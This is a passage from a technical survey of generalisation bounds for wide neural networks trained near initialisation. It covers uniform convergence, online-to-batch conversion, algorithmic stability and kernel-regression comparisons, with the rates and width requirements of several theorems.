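R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ √Rₙ(f) · (Rad + √(b/n)) + Rad² + b/n,

where b is the largest loss in the set and Rad is now the Rademacher complexity of the functions in the set, at its worst over samples of size n. When the training loss is near zero, Rad² replaces Rad, and a complexity of order 1/√n gives a gap of order 1/n. The inequality still holds for every function in the set at once.

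It gives a rate of 1/(nγ⁴) for Ji and Telgarsky's set, because the set's Rademacher complexity is of order 1/(γ²√n). Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, improved this to 1/(nγ²) for two-layer networks by using a smaller set. The earlier set limits only the movement of each neuron, to C/√m with C of order 1/γ² up to logarithms, so all m neurons together could move a total distance of C. By an inequality of the kind Ji and Telgarsky use for training, the squared distance of gradient descent from the reference point is at most C, so the distance is at most √C, of order 1/γ. Lei and colleagues add this limit to the set. For γ = 0.1, this reduces the number of examples the bound requires by a factor of 100.

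To use both constraints, Lei and colleagues split the sum inside the Rademacher complexity. For each neuron, they separate the training inputs on which it starts near its switching point from the rest. The nearby inputs are few, so the crude limit on each neuron's movement suffices for them. On the rest, the change in the neuron's output is linear in its weights, so the ball around the reference point gives √(C/n). The nearby inputs' contribution shrinks with the width, roughly as m^(−1/4), and squaring the remaining √(C/n) gives C/n. They also define the radius through the reference network's population loss instead of its training loss, so that the set does not depend on the sample.

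For data with NTK margin γ, their theorem requires a width of order 1/γ⁸ up to logarithms, as Ji and Telgarsky's does, and a total training time ηT = n. With high probability, the population logistic loss averaged over the training steps is then of order 1/(nγ²) up to logarithms. Work by Shamir and by Schliserman and Koren on separable data indicates that this dependence on n and γ can be improved by at most logarithmic factors. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024) had already proved a 1/n rate in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* using algorithmic stability, but only for smooth activations and on average over training sets.

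### Deep ReLU networks

Depth makes the statistical step harder because a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The standard Rademacher bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of the weight matrices, and if each norm exceeds 1 by a fixed factor, the product grows exponentially with the number of layers L. An earlier bound for lazily trained deep ReLU networks, by Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu, contained this product and a factor of √m. It was of order e^(O(L))·√(m/n)/γ, so it got worse as the network got wider.

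Li, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, removed both factors. They assume that a unit-length displacement of all the layers together separates the training data with margin γ in the linearised model, and they keep the structure of the argument for two-layer networks. Close to the initial weights a deep ReLU network is almost convex along the path of gradient descent. After each step the squared distance to a good reference network W̄ satisfies

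‖W(t+1) − W̄‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W̄‖² − η·(loss of W(t)) + 3η·(loss of W̄),

where both losses are training losses. Adding up the steps keeps every iterate near W̄ and makes the average training loss fall as 1/T.

For the Rademacher complexity, Li and colleagues avoid multiplying norms. They write the difference between the trained network and the initial one as a sum of L terms, one per layer. Each term contains the displacement of its own layer exactly once, between the initial network's activations below that layer and a matrix that describes the layers above it. Near initialisation that matrix has norm of order L/√m, because training switches only a few neurons. The output weights have total length √m, which cancels the 1/√m. Summing over the layers gives a complexity of order L²·√(F/n), where F is the squared radius of the set, itself of order L²/γ² up to logarithms. Squaring the complexity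 gives L⁴·L²/(nγ²), hence

average population loss = O(L⁶/(nγ²)), up to logarithms.

The fast-rate inequality also needs a limit b on the loss over all possible inputs, which could reintroduce exponential factors. Li and colleagues first prove that on any finite list of N inputs the hidden layers move only by an amount of order L²/√m times the radius, provided that m exceeds a multiple of log N. They then place a grid of inputs on the sphere, with spacing exponentially small in L, and approximate every other input by its nearest grid point. The grid has exponentially many points, but the required width depends on N only through log N, which grows in proportion to d·L and the logarithm of m.

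Uniform convergence can therefore give a 1/n rate, but this requires a smooth loss, a training loss near zero and a set that stays close enough to the path of gradient descent. The bound still grows quickly with depth. For L = 10 and γ = 0.1, L⁶/γ² is 10⁸, so the bound is vacuous below about a hundred million examples even with every constant set to 1. The required width, of order L¹⁶·d/γ⁸ up to logarithms, exceeds 10²⁴.

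Li and colleagues tested the rate on 2-XOR data, for which γ is of order 1/d and the bound becomes d²/n. They trained two-layer networks of width 128 for 500 steps, varying n with d fixed at 6 in one experiment and varying d with n fixed at 64 in the other. The test error was about 0.15·d²/n in both. This supports the dependence on n and on the margin, at a width far below any the theorem covers. The experiments could not test the factor L⁶, because the networks had a single hidden layer. In six dimensions the distribution has only 64 possible inputs, and 64 independent draws would include about 63% of them, so part of the improvement with n may come from having seen more of the test points during training.

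All the margin-based theorems rule out label noise, a restriction that the theorem of Arora and colleagues formally avoids. They assume a margin that holds for almost every pair (x, y), but an input that can appear with either label would need an output that is both positive and negative. If even 1% of the labels flip at random, no margin γ exists for the distribution. A finite sample without parallel inputs still has a margin, but it applies only to that sample, and it shrinks as the network has to separate more mislabelled points from their neighbours.

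## Proofs that bound the trained network's error directly

Uniform convergence bounds the trained network's generalisation gap by bounding the gap for every network in a ball around the random initialisation. Two other techniques avoid taking a supremum over a set of networks. Online-to-batch conversion tests each network along the training path on an example that training has not used yet. Stability arguments measure how much replacing one training example changes the trained network. Both techniques still need a proof that training succeeds, and for neural networks that proof again relies on the weights staying near their initial values.

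### Testing each network on the next example

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights on one example at a time,

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − η ∇ℓ(Wᵢ; zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) and ℓ(W; z) is the loss on z of the network with weights W. Suppose that SGD makes a single pass through the data, so that it uses each example exactly once. The weights Wᵢ then depend on the random start and on z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, but not on zᵢ. The example zᵢ is a fresh draw from the distribution, and the expected value of ℓ(Wᵢ; zᵢ), given everything that happened before step i, is exactly the population loss R(Wᵢ).

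The n differences R(Wᵢ) − ℓ(Wᵢ; zᵢ) are not independent, but each has mean zero given the earlier ones. Sums of this kind, called martingales, concentrate almost as well as sums of independent terms. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/n) Σᵢ R(Wᵢ) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Wᵢ; zᵢ) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

The left-hand side is the expected population loss of a network picked at random from the n networks along the path. The first term on the right is the running loss, which can be recorded during training. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.024. The bound contains no measure of complexity. If the labels are coin flips, the earlier examples don't help predict the next label, so the running error rate is about one half for a network of any size. The bound is then slightly above one half, which is close to the true error rate.

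The argument works only for a single pass over the data, because on a second pass Wᵢ already depends on zᵢ. Practitioners usually train for many passes, often until the network interpolates the data, so the inequality does not cover the network they end up with. It also applies to an average over the training path, not to the final weights.

### Cao and Gu's theorem for deep ReLU networks

The running loss is available only after training, so a theorem has to bound it in advance. If the loss were convex in the weights, a classical argument would do this. Let W* be any fixed weight vector, D its distance from W₁, and G a limit on the length of the gradients. Expanding the square ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − W*‖² and applying convexity gives

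2η (ℓ(Wᵢ; zᵢ) − ℓ(W*; zᵢ)) ≤ ‖Wᵢ − W*‖² − ‖Wᵢ₊₁ − W*‖² + η²G².

Summing the n inequalities cancels all the distances except the first and the last. With step size η = D/(G√n), the average running loss exceeds the average loss of W* by at most DG/√n.

*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (Cao and Gu, 2019) extends this argument to deep ReLU networks with the logistic loss. In its scaling, the gradient with respect to each of the L weight matrices has length of order √m, and each matrix of W* differs from its starting value by at most R/√m, where R is chosen in advance. Over all L matrices, D is R√(L/m) and G is of order √(Lm), so their product is of order LR and the width m cancels.

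A network's loss is not convex in its weights in general, but it is almost convex near initialisation. There the network is almost linear in its weights, and the loss is a convex function of its output. If every weight matrix stays within distance ω of its initial value, the network differs from its linear approximation by at most a term of order ω^(1/3)·L²·√(m log m) times the distance between the weights where the approximation is taken and those where it is evaluated. For ω = R/√m this error is of order L³R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms. It shrinks slowly as the network widens because ReLU neurons switch on and off. The classical convex argument therefore still works, with a small extra error at each step.

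The comparison point can then be a linearised network instead of a real one. The reference class contains all functions

f(x; W₁) + ⟨∇f(x; W₁), V⟩

in which each matrix of the displacement V has length at most R/√m. If the width is at least n⁷ times a polynomial in R and L, up to logarithms, then with high probability the error rate of a network picked at random from the path is at most

(smallest value in the class of (4/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢf(xᵢ))) + O(LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)),

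where ℓ is the logistic loss. The factor 4 converts logistic loss into error rate.

A larger R admits functions that fit the data better but raises LR/√n. When R is near zero, the class contains little besides the untrained network, whose outputs are close to zero if the initialisation is symmetric. The first term is then about 4 log 2 ≈ 2.8, so the bound is vacuous. If the data have an NTK margin γ, choosing R of order 1/γ, up to logarithms, makes the first term smaller than 1/√n, and the bound becomes L/(γ√n). With random labels the theorem is vacuous, like the other margin bounds, although the running loss would have given the correct value of about one half.

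Cao and Gu also restate the theorem in terms of label complexity. The error rate is then at most of order L·√(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ/n), up to logarithms, where Θ is the NTK matrix for all layers and ỹ is any vector whose entries have the same signs as the labels and absolute values of at least 1. The entries of ỹ can differ from the labels because a classifier doesn't have to output exactly ±1. The smallest possible value of √(ỹᵀΘ⁻¹ỹ) is the reciprocal of the largest margin on the training set.

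In this version, the step size is proportional to R, which depends on all the labels, so Wᵢ is no longer independent of zᵢ. Using a list of values fixed in advance, as Arora and colleagues did for the radius of their ball, solves this problem.

The width n⁷ comes from a crude bound on how far SGD moves from its start. The proof adds up the lengths of all n steps, which gives a distance of order R√(n/m), but SGD probably travels much less because successive steps partly cancel. Ignoring factors in R and L, near-convexity with an error as small as 1/√n holds only within a distance of order (nm)^(−3/8), so the proof requires √(n/m) ≤ (nm)^(−3/8), or m ≥ n⁷. For n = 10,000 that is 10²⁸ neurons per layer, before including the factors in R and L.

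### A limit on the total number of mistakes

Ji and Telgarsky's gradient-descent theorem needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach an error rate of ε. In the same paper, their theorem for one-pass SGD on two-layer ReLU networks needs only about 1/ε. The proof tracks q = 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))), the absolute slope of the logistic loss. This quantity lies between 0 and 1 and is at least ½ on every misclassified example, so the error rate is at most twice its average.

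Each SGD step has a length proportional to q on the current example and, under an NTK margin γ with η = 1, moves the weights at least about γq/2 along the separating direction. The weights stay within a distance of order 1/γ of their start, up to logarithmic factors, so the sum of q over all steps is at most of order 1/γ², however many examples SGD sees. Similarly, the perceptron, a linear classifier that changes its weights only after a mistake, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on unit-length inputs with margin γ.

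The conversion to population loss also improves, because q varies little when it is usually small. With probability at least 1 − δ, Ji and Telgarsky show that

Σᵢ (population average of q at Wᵢ) ≤ 4 Σᵢ (q on example zᵢ) + 4 log(1/δ).

Both terms on the right stay bounded as n grows, so the average error rate along the path falls as 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, SGD needs about 2,000 examples, compared with four million in the gradient-descent theorem. Both results require a width of order 1/γ⁸.

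On the 2-XOR data, where γ is of order 1/d, the theorem requires about d² examples. Wei and others had already proved that every classifier built on the NTK needs on the order of d² examples for this distribution, so a better analysis of lazy training could improve the rate here by at most logarithmic factors.

### The gap as the advantage of having seen an example

Proofs based on algorithmic stability allow many passes through the data. Let W be the weights after training on S, and let W⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weights after training on S with zᵢ replaced by an independent draw z̃ᵢ. Two observations link W and W⁽ⁱ⁾ to the generalisation gap.

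- W has never met z̃ᵢ, so the expected value of ℓ(W; z̃ᵢ) is the expected population loss of W.
- The pairs (W, zᵢ) and (W⁽ⁱ⁾, z̃ᵢ) have the same distribution, because each consists of a trained network and one of its own training examples. The expected value of ℓ(W; zᵢ) therefore equals that of ℓ(W⁽ⁱ⁾; z̃ᵢ).

Subtracting the second expectation from the first and averaging over i gives

E[R(W) − Rₙ(W)] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(W; z̃ᵢ) − ℓ(W⁽ⁱ⁾; z̃ᵢ)].

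Both losses on the right are measured on the same example z̃ᵢ, which was in the training set for W⁽ⁱ⁾ but not for W. The expected gap therefore exactly equals the average reduction in loss on an example from training on it.

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. Let W be the average of n numbers with variance σ², and let the loss be ½(W − z)². Replacing one number moves the average by (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ)/n, and the expected gap between test and training loss is σ²/n. With 100 numbers of variance 1, the gap is 0.01.

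For a network, one bounds the right-hand side through the distance between W and W⁽ⁱ⁾. Suppose that the loss is non-negative and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most ρ. Write Δ² for the average over i of the expected squared distance E‖W − W⁽ⁱ⁾‖². Then

E[R(W) − Rₙ(W)] ≤ √(2ρ·E[Rₙ(W)])·Δ + ρΔ²/2.

The square root appears because a smooth non-negative loss has a small gradient wherever the loss is small. When the training loss is close to zero, replacing an example changes the trained network less, and the gap shrinks faster.

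The on-average stability used here avoids Zhang and colleagues' objection to uniform stability because Δ is an average over training sets drawn from the actual distribution. But the resulting bounds hold only on average over training sets, not with high probability.

### Why two training runs stay close

Run gradient descent from the same start on S and on S with zᵢ replaced. At each step the two runs share n − 1 examples and differ in one. The differing example pushes them apart by at most 2ηG/n, where G again limits the gradient length. The shared examples act on the existing difference between the runs, multiplying it by

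I − ηM,

where M is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the shared loss, averaged along the segment between the two weight vectors. If the loss is convex, all eigenvalues of M are non-negative, and for a small enough step size the multiplication cannot lengthen the difference. After T steps the runs are at most 2GηT/n apart. With G = 1, ηT = 100 and n = 10,000, that is 0.02.

If the smallest eigenvalue of M is −c instead, each step can lengthen the difference by a factor of 1 + ηc, and T steps can lengthen it by up to e^(cηT). A stability proof for networks therefore has to show that c is small. For the squared loss ½(f − y)², the Hessian is

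∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)·∇²f.

The first matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In a two-layer network with fixed output weights, the second derivative of f is block diagonal, with one block (aᵣ/√m)·σ″(wᵣᵀx)·xxᵀ per neuron. Its norm is therefore the norm of its largest block, which is of order 1/√m. As long as the error |f − y| stays bounded, c is at most of order 1/√m.

Ignoring constants, the growth factor is then about e^(ηT/√m), which stays bounded when the width m is at least of order (ηT)². For ηT = 100, a width of 10,000 gives a factor of e ≈ 2.7. A width of 100 gives e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, which makes the bound useless.

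The error |f − y| has to stay bounded along the whole segment between the two runs, and the published width conditions differ on this point. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) bounds the distance between the runs by a multiple of √(ηT). The smallest eigenvalue is then at least of order −√(ηT/m), and the growth factor stays bounded if m is of order (ηT)³. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei, Jin and Ying, 2022) shows that the distance is at most of order (ηT)^(3/2)/n, which reduces the condition to m of order (ηT)² + (ηT)⁵/n². For n = 10,000, (ηT)² is the larger term as long as ηT stays below about 460.

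This derivation fails for ReLU networks because a ReLU neuron has no second derivative at its switching point. Two runs on opposite sides of that point receive different gradients even when their weights are arbitrarily close, so the training examples they share can push them apart. Zhou and colleagues note that stability analyses of neural networks have so far covered only smooth activations.

### Rates and widths for two-layer networks

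Richards and Kuzborskij study gradient descent with the squared loss on two-layer networks whose activation is bounded and has bounded first and second derivatives, such as the sigmoid. Combining the stability recursion with the bound on the gap gives

E[gap after T steps] ≤ C·(η/n + η²T/n²)·Σₜ E[Rₙ(Wₜ)].

The expected gap is small if the training loss falls quickly. The proof bounds the sum by comparing the path with an arbitrary reference network W*, as in the convex argument. The average training loss is at most Rₙ(W*) + ‖W* − W(0)‖²/(ηT), plus terms that account for the remaining non-convexity. One of these terms is of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m, and making it smaller than 1/(ηT) requires a width m of order (ηT)⁵.

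When ηT = n and the labels are noise-free, the expected population loss is at most of order ‖Ŵ − W(0)‖²/n, where Ŵ is the interpolating network closest to W(0). Choosing the linearised solution as the reference gives a bound of order yᵀH⁻¹y/n, up to logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the expected absolute error is then at most of order √(yᵀH⁻¹y/n), the same form as the main term of Arora and colleagues' theorem.

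The technique can also handle label noise, where the label-complexity bound fails. Suppose a network W* at a bounded distance from the start has the smallest possible population loss, σ². If gradient descent stops when ηT = n^α with α < 1, then

E[R(W(T))] ≤ (1 + C/n^(1−α))·(σ² + O(‖W* − W(0)‖²/n^α)),

which tends to σ² as n grows. The bound compares the trained network with a reference that ignores the noise, and stopping early keeps training from fitting it.

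Lei, Jin and Ying obtain the same rates at smaller widths by proving that the weights stay closer to their initial values. When ηT is of order √n and a good network lies within a bounded distance of the initial weights, the squared distance the weights travel stays bounded, whereas the earlier analysis let it grow in proportion to ηT. The table assumes that such a network exists.

| Setting | Excess population loss | Width, Richards and Kuzborskij | Width, Lei, Jin and Ying |
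|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, ηT = √n | 1/√n | n^(5/2), or 10¹⁰ for n = 10,000 | n^(3/2), or 10⁶ |
| Best network has zero loss, ηT = n | 1/n | n⁵, or 10²⁰ | n³, or 10¹² |

These proofs also cover SGD that samples training examples with replacement, which online-to-batch conversion does not allow. This form of SGD reaches the same rates as full gradient descent with about n gradient evaluations, compared with n^(3/2) in the noisy setting and n² in the other.

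For classification with an NTK margin γ, Taheri and Thrampoulidis prove a generalisation gap of order 1/(γ²n) for two-layer networks with smooth activations. Their analysis replaces near-convexity with a weaker property that compares the loss at two points using only the segment between them. On XOR data, where 1/γ grows in proportion to d, they need a width polynomial in d.

### Deep networks with smooth activations

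Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the stability argument to networks with L hidden layers. Within distance r of the start, the second derivative of the output has norm of order r^(3L)/√m, so at a given width, near-convexity is lost quickly as the weights move. Let r* be the distance from the start to a network that fits the training data. Keeping the Hessian norm times r*² below a constant requires a width of order r*^(6L+4), as in their theorem. Under an NTK margin γ, r* is of order 1/γ up to logarithms.

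The resulting test loss is of order e^(O(L))/(γ²n) after about n steps. The exponential factor is the squared gradient length of a deep network at random initialisation, which multiplies the squared distance in the bound on the gap. For noisy data, Taheri and colleagues prove a rate of 1/√n after √n steps, but for a width of order n^(3L+3), which is 10⁴⁸ with three hidden layers and n = 10,000.

A more practical form of their bound on the expected gap is (2.2/n)·Σₜ Rₙ(Wₜ), which contains only recorded training losses. They evaluated it for networks with two hidden layers on two-class versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, with widths from 250 to 600 and between 2,000 and 12,000 training examples. The bound was non-vacuous and followed the measured gap well. They caution that the width condition cannot be checked in practice and that they used one training set in place of an average. If r* =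 1, the width condition for two hidden layers requires at least 6¹⁶ (about 3 × 10¹²) neurons per layer, multiplied by a constant that depends on depth. The agreement suggests, but does not prove, that a bound of this form may hold far outside the theorem's conditions.

### Whether kernel-free proofs leave the lazy regime

The full title of Richards and Kuzborskij's paper ends with "without the Neural Tangent Kernel". This is accurate in that the proof uses no kernel matrix or smallest eigenvalue, works for any starting weights, and compares the trained network with other networks instead of linearised ones. But its width conditions still force training to be lazy.

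Gradient descent on a smooth loss moves the weights a total distance of at most order √(ηT), because each step lowers the loss, which starts at a bounded value. The root-mean-square movement per neuron is therefore √(ηT/m) for m neurons, which is at most 1/(ηT) when m is at least (ηT)³. The second derivative of the output is of order 1/√m, so the network differs from its linearisation by at most order ηT/√m, or 1/√(ηT) at that width. For ηT = 100 and m = 10⁶, each neuron moves by about 0.01 and the outputs differ by about 0.1, ignoring constants.

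Comparing the trained network with real networks, rather than linearised ones, can give a tighter bound than one based on label complexity, but not by much in the range where the proof applies. A reference network W* helps only if ‖W* − W(0)‖²/(ηT) is small, so it must lie within √(ηT) of the initialisation W(0). At the width (ηT)⁵ that the bound on population loss requires, every network in that region agrees with its linearisation to within order (ηT)^(−3/2). If an interpolating network is close enough to help, its linearisation therefore nearly interpolates the data too.

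Taheri and colleagues let the weights move a distance of order m^(1/(6L+4)), which grows with the width m. They describe their theorem for noisy data as operating almost in the NTK regime. With three hidden layers of a million neurons each, the distance is about 1.9, ignoring constants, while each square weight matrix starts with a Frobenius norm of about a million.

Their paper also proves a result outside the lazy regime, using neither stability nor uniform convergence. For XOR data with d coordinates, a two-layer network of constant width with a quadratic activation learns the labels after log d steps of SGD, if the step size equals the width. It uses about d examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about d² for lazy training. The proof tracks the useful and noisy parts of each neuron's weights through every step, which is possible because the data distribution and the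 activation are simple.

### Rates and widths under an NTK margin

The next table lists the classification theorems, including those that use uniform convergence. Entries omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the last column uses γ = 0.1 and L = 3 hidden layers. Most of the rates and widths come from a comparison by Li and colleagues. The entry for Cao and Gu follows from setting R = 1/γ, and the factor d in the entry for Li and colleagues comes from their theorem.

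| Theorem | Technique | Network | Gap or population error | Required width | Width at γ = 0.1, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | uniform convergence | two-layer ReLU | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Lei, Wang and colleagues | uniform convergence | two-layer ReLU | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu | uniform convergence | deep ReLU | e^(O(L))·√(m/n)/γ | L²²/γ⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
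| Li and colleagues | uniform convergence | deep ReLU | L⁶/(γ²n) | d·L¹⁶/γ⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ times d |
| Cao and Gu | online-to-batch | deep ReLU | L/(γ√n) | at least n⁷ | at least 10²⁸ for n = 10,000 |
| Ji and Telgarsky, SGD | online-to-batch | two-layer ReLU | 1/(γ²n) | 1/γ⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | stability | two-layer smooth | 1/(γ²n) | polynomial in d on XOR data | – |
| Taheri and colleagues | stability | deep smooth | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) | 1/γ^(6L+4) | 10²² |

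All three techniques reach 1/(γ²n) for two-layer networks, so avoiding the supremum over a function class has not improved the dependence on n or γ. The numerator of each bound is the squared distance from the initialisation to a network that fits the data. The techniques differ more in what they cover, since stability requires a smooth activation and online-to-batch conversion requires a single pass over the data. For deep networks, the factor L⁶ is not clearly better than an exponential one at small depth, since at L = 3 it equals 729, about the same as e^(2.2L).

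Even the smallest widths in the table are far larger than anyone uses in practice. A two-layer network with 10⁸ neurons and the 784 inputs of MNIST has about 78 billion first-layer weights. In a deep network with layers of 4 × 10¹⁵ neurons, ignoring the factor d, every square weight matrix would have about 2 × 10³¹ entries. The widths are so large because the theorems require near-linearity or near-convexity at every point the weights might reach, and the available estimates of how far the weights move grow with 1/γ.

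## Proofs that compare the network with kernel regression

The proofs in the last two sections use lazy training to keep the weights in a region where the loss is well behaved. Regression allows a more direct approach. A very wide network trained lazily makes nearly the same predictions as a kernel method that uses the fixed NTK, and statisticians had already worked out the error rates of kernel methods. A proof of this third type bounds the distance between their predictions and then adds the known error of the kernel method. It needs no supremum over a set of networks.

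### The kernel method and its two exponents

Let f*(x) be the average label at input x, which is the best possible prediction under the squared loss. The proofs bound the excess loss of a predictor f,

R(f) − R(f*) = ½ E (f(x) − f*(x))²,

instead of the generalisation gap. The kernel method is gradient descent on functions. It starts from g₀ = 0 and repeats

gₖ₊₁ = gₖ − (η/n) Σᵢ (gₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) K(xᵢ, ·),

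where K is the infinite-width NTK. The training loss is now an average over the n examples, and the product t = ηT measures how long training lasts.

The error depends on how the kernel acts on the whole input distribution, not only on the training inputs. Multiplying a function by K(x, ·) and averaging over inputs is a linear operation on functions, with eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … and corresponding eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues of H/n approach the μᵢ as n grows. With unlimited data, gradient descent run for time t would multiply the error along eigenfunction i by about e^(−μᵢt). It would therefore learn the parts of the target with μᵢ well above 1/t and little of the parts with μᵢ well below 1/t.

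The smoothness β describes how much of the target lies along the large eigenvalues. If f* has coefficients cᵢ along the eigenfunctions, the source condition requires

Σᵢ cᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β) ≤ B²

for some finite B. A larger β is a stricter condition. At β = ½, the sum is the squared distance that the linearised network's weights must travel to represent f*, so noise-free labels have a label complexity of at most B² for every n. The condition also limits the part of the target that gradient descent has not yet learned:

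Σᵢ e^(−2μᵢt) cᵢ² ≤ B² · (largest value of μ^(2β) e^(−2μt)) = B² (β/(e·t))^(2β).

This error, the bias, falls as t^(−2β).

The effective dimension N(λ) = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ) is roughly the number of eigenvalues above λ. The second condition is that N(λ) is at most a constant times λ^(−α), for some α between 0 and 1. (In this section α is this exponent, not the output scale used earlier.) Every bounded kernel satisfies the condition with α = 1, because its eigenvalues have a finite sum. If μᵢ = 1/i², then α = ½, ten eigenvalues are at least 0.01, and N(0.01) is about 15. For two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over the sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalues fall as i^(−d/(d−1)), so α = (d − 1)/d, which is ½ on a circle and very close to 1 for images.

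### Why training should stop early

Label noise adds a second error, the variance, which grows during training. Estimating one coefficient from n noisy labels gives an error of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. By time t, gradient descent has fitted about N(1/t) coefficients, noise included, so the variance is of order t^α/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

excess loss ≤ t^(−2β) + t^α/n.

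Zhou and colleagues prove this in their paper on deep ReLU networks, with extra terms that are smaller than these two when t is below n.

Take β = ½, α = 1 and n = 10,000. At t = 10, the sum is 0.1 + 0.001, and most of the error comes from the unlearned part of the target. At t = 100 it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. At t = 1,000 it is 0.001 + 0.1, and most of the error comes from fitted noise. In general the two terms are equal at

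t = n^(1/(2β+α)), which gives an excess loss of order n^(−2β/(2β+α)).

The theorems usually require 2β + α > 1, so that this stopping time is below n.

The rate n^(−2β/(2β+α)) is minimax-optimal, meaning that for any method of turning n examples into a predictor, the error is at least a constant times this rate on some distribution satisfying the two conditions. The lower bound assumes that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1/α) and no faster. Because optimality concerns the worst case over the whole class of targets, another method can do much better on a particular target.

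The best stopping time depends on β, which nobody knows in advance. Practitioners can choose it by measuring the error on held-out data.

### From exponential to polynomial width

*Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2020) was the first paper to prove the optimal rate for a trained neural network. It analyses two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained by a single pass of SGD, with the weights averaged over the training path. Earlier comparisons between networks and kernels held on the training inputs, or at each input separately with high probability. Bounding the error on new data requires the two predictors to be close across the whole input distribution, and Nitanda and Suzuki proved this without assuming anything about the smallest eigenvalue of H.

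Their algorithm adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the initial weights, instead of stopping early. The best λ is n^(−1/(2β+α)), the reciprocal of the optimal stopping time. Like early stopping, the penalty suppresses the directions with eigenvalues below λ. The theorem covers β between ½ and 1, but it requires a width that grows exponentially with n.

Nguyen and Mücke (2023), in *How many Neurons do we need?*, reduced the required width to a polynomial for two-layer smooth networks trained by full gradient descent. Both proofs use the kernel of the finite network, which for two layers is a sum of m independent random terms. Because the terms are independent, one can show that the finite kernel has the same effective dimension as its limit. In a deep network, each neuron's gradient depends on the weights of other layers, so the terms are no longer independent.

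The papers on deep networks avoid the problem by comparing the trained network directly with the infinite-width kernel. For smooth activations, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, prove that after T steps of gradient descent the mean squared distance between the predictions of the network and of the kernel method is at most of order

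d(ηT)⁴/m,

times logarithms and a factor C^L that is exponential in the depth. The proof adds three distances:

- The network differs from its linearisation by order (ηT)³/m. The squared distance that the weights travel is at most 4ηT, and within that distance the network's second derivative is small.
- The linearised network follows the gradients of the real one, so it differs from gradient descent with the finite-width kernel by order (ηT)⁴/m.
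- The finite-width kernel differs from its limit by at most order √(d/m), at all pairs of inputs at once. If two kernels differ by at most ε everywhere, their gradient-descent predictors differ by at most order (ηT)²ε. Squaring gives d(ηT)⁴/m.

The network must be wide enough to make this gap as small as the kernel method's error, (ηT)^(−2β). This requires a width m of order d(ηT)^(2β+4), which is d·n^((2β+4)/(2β+α)) at the optimal stopping time.

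For β = ½ and α = 1, the rate is n^(−0.5), the stopping time n^0.5 and the width d·n^2.5. For β = 1 and α = ½, the rate is n^(−0.8), the stopping time n^0.4 and the width d·n^2.4. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the excess loss is 0.01 in the first case and 0.0006 in the second. A smoother target therefore needs fewer examples, less training and a slightly narrower network.

| Theorem | Network and training | Required width, without logarithms and constants | Width for β = ½, α = 1, n = 10,000 |
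|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and Suzuki | two-layer smooth, averaged SGD | exponential in n | – |
| Nguyen and Mücke | two-layer smooth, gradient descent | d⁵·n^(max(2β, 3−4β)/(2β+α)) | 100·d⁵ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep ReLU, gradient descent | the larger of L²²·d³·n^(7/(2β+α)) and L¹⁴·n^((6β+12)/(2β+α)) | at least 10³⁰·L¹⁴ |
| Zhou and colleagues | deep smooth, gradient descent | C^L·d·n^((2β+4)/(2β+α)) | 10¹⁰·C^L·d |
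| Zhou and colleagues | deep smooth, SGD | C^L·d·n^((2β+5)/(2β+α)) | 10¹²·C^L·d |

The proofs require much wider networks for ReLU because its neurons switch on and off. The squared gap to the kernel method shrinks only as m^(−1/3), so halving it takes a network eight times as wide, compared with twice as wide for smooth activations. However, the ReLU theorem depends on depth polynomially instead of exponentially.

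The rates also apply only to very large samples. For the deep smooth network with δ = 0.05, the formal theorem requires n to be at least about 400 million when β = ½ and α = 1, and about 20 million when β = 1 and α = ½. Its bound also includes a factor of log⁴(n/δ). In the first case, at the smallest permitted n, the rate is 0.00005 and this factor is about 270,000, so the bound is about 13 even with every other constant set to 1. By comparison, always predicting zero has an excess loss of at most ½, because the labels lie between −1 and 1.

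Depth also plays a limited role in these proofs, because the earlier layers act as fixed random features. The proofs apply the duplicated-neuron start to the last hidden layer, so the two halves' contributions to the gradients of all earlier layers cancel at initialisation. The limiting kernel therefore contains only the last hidden layer's gradients.

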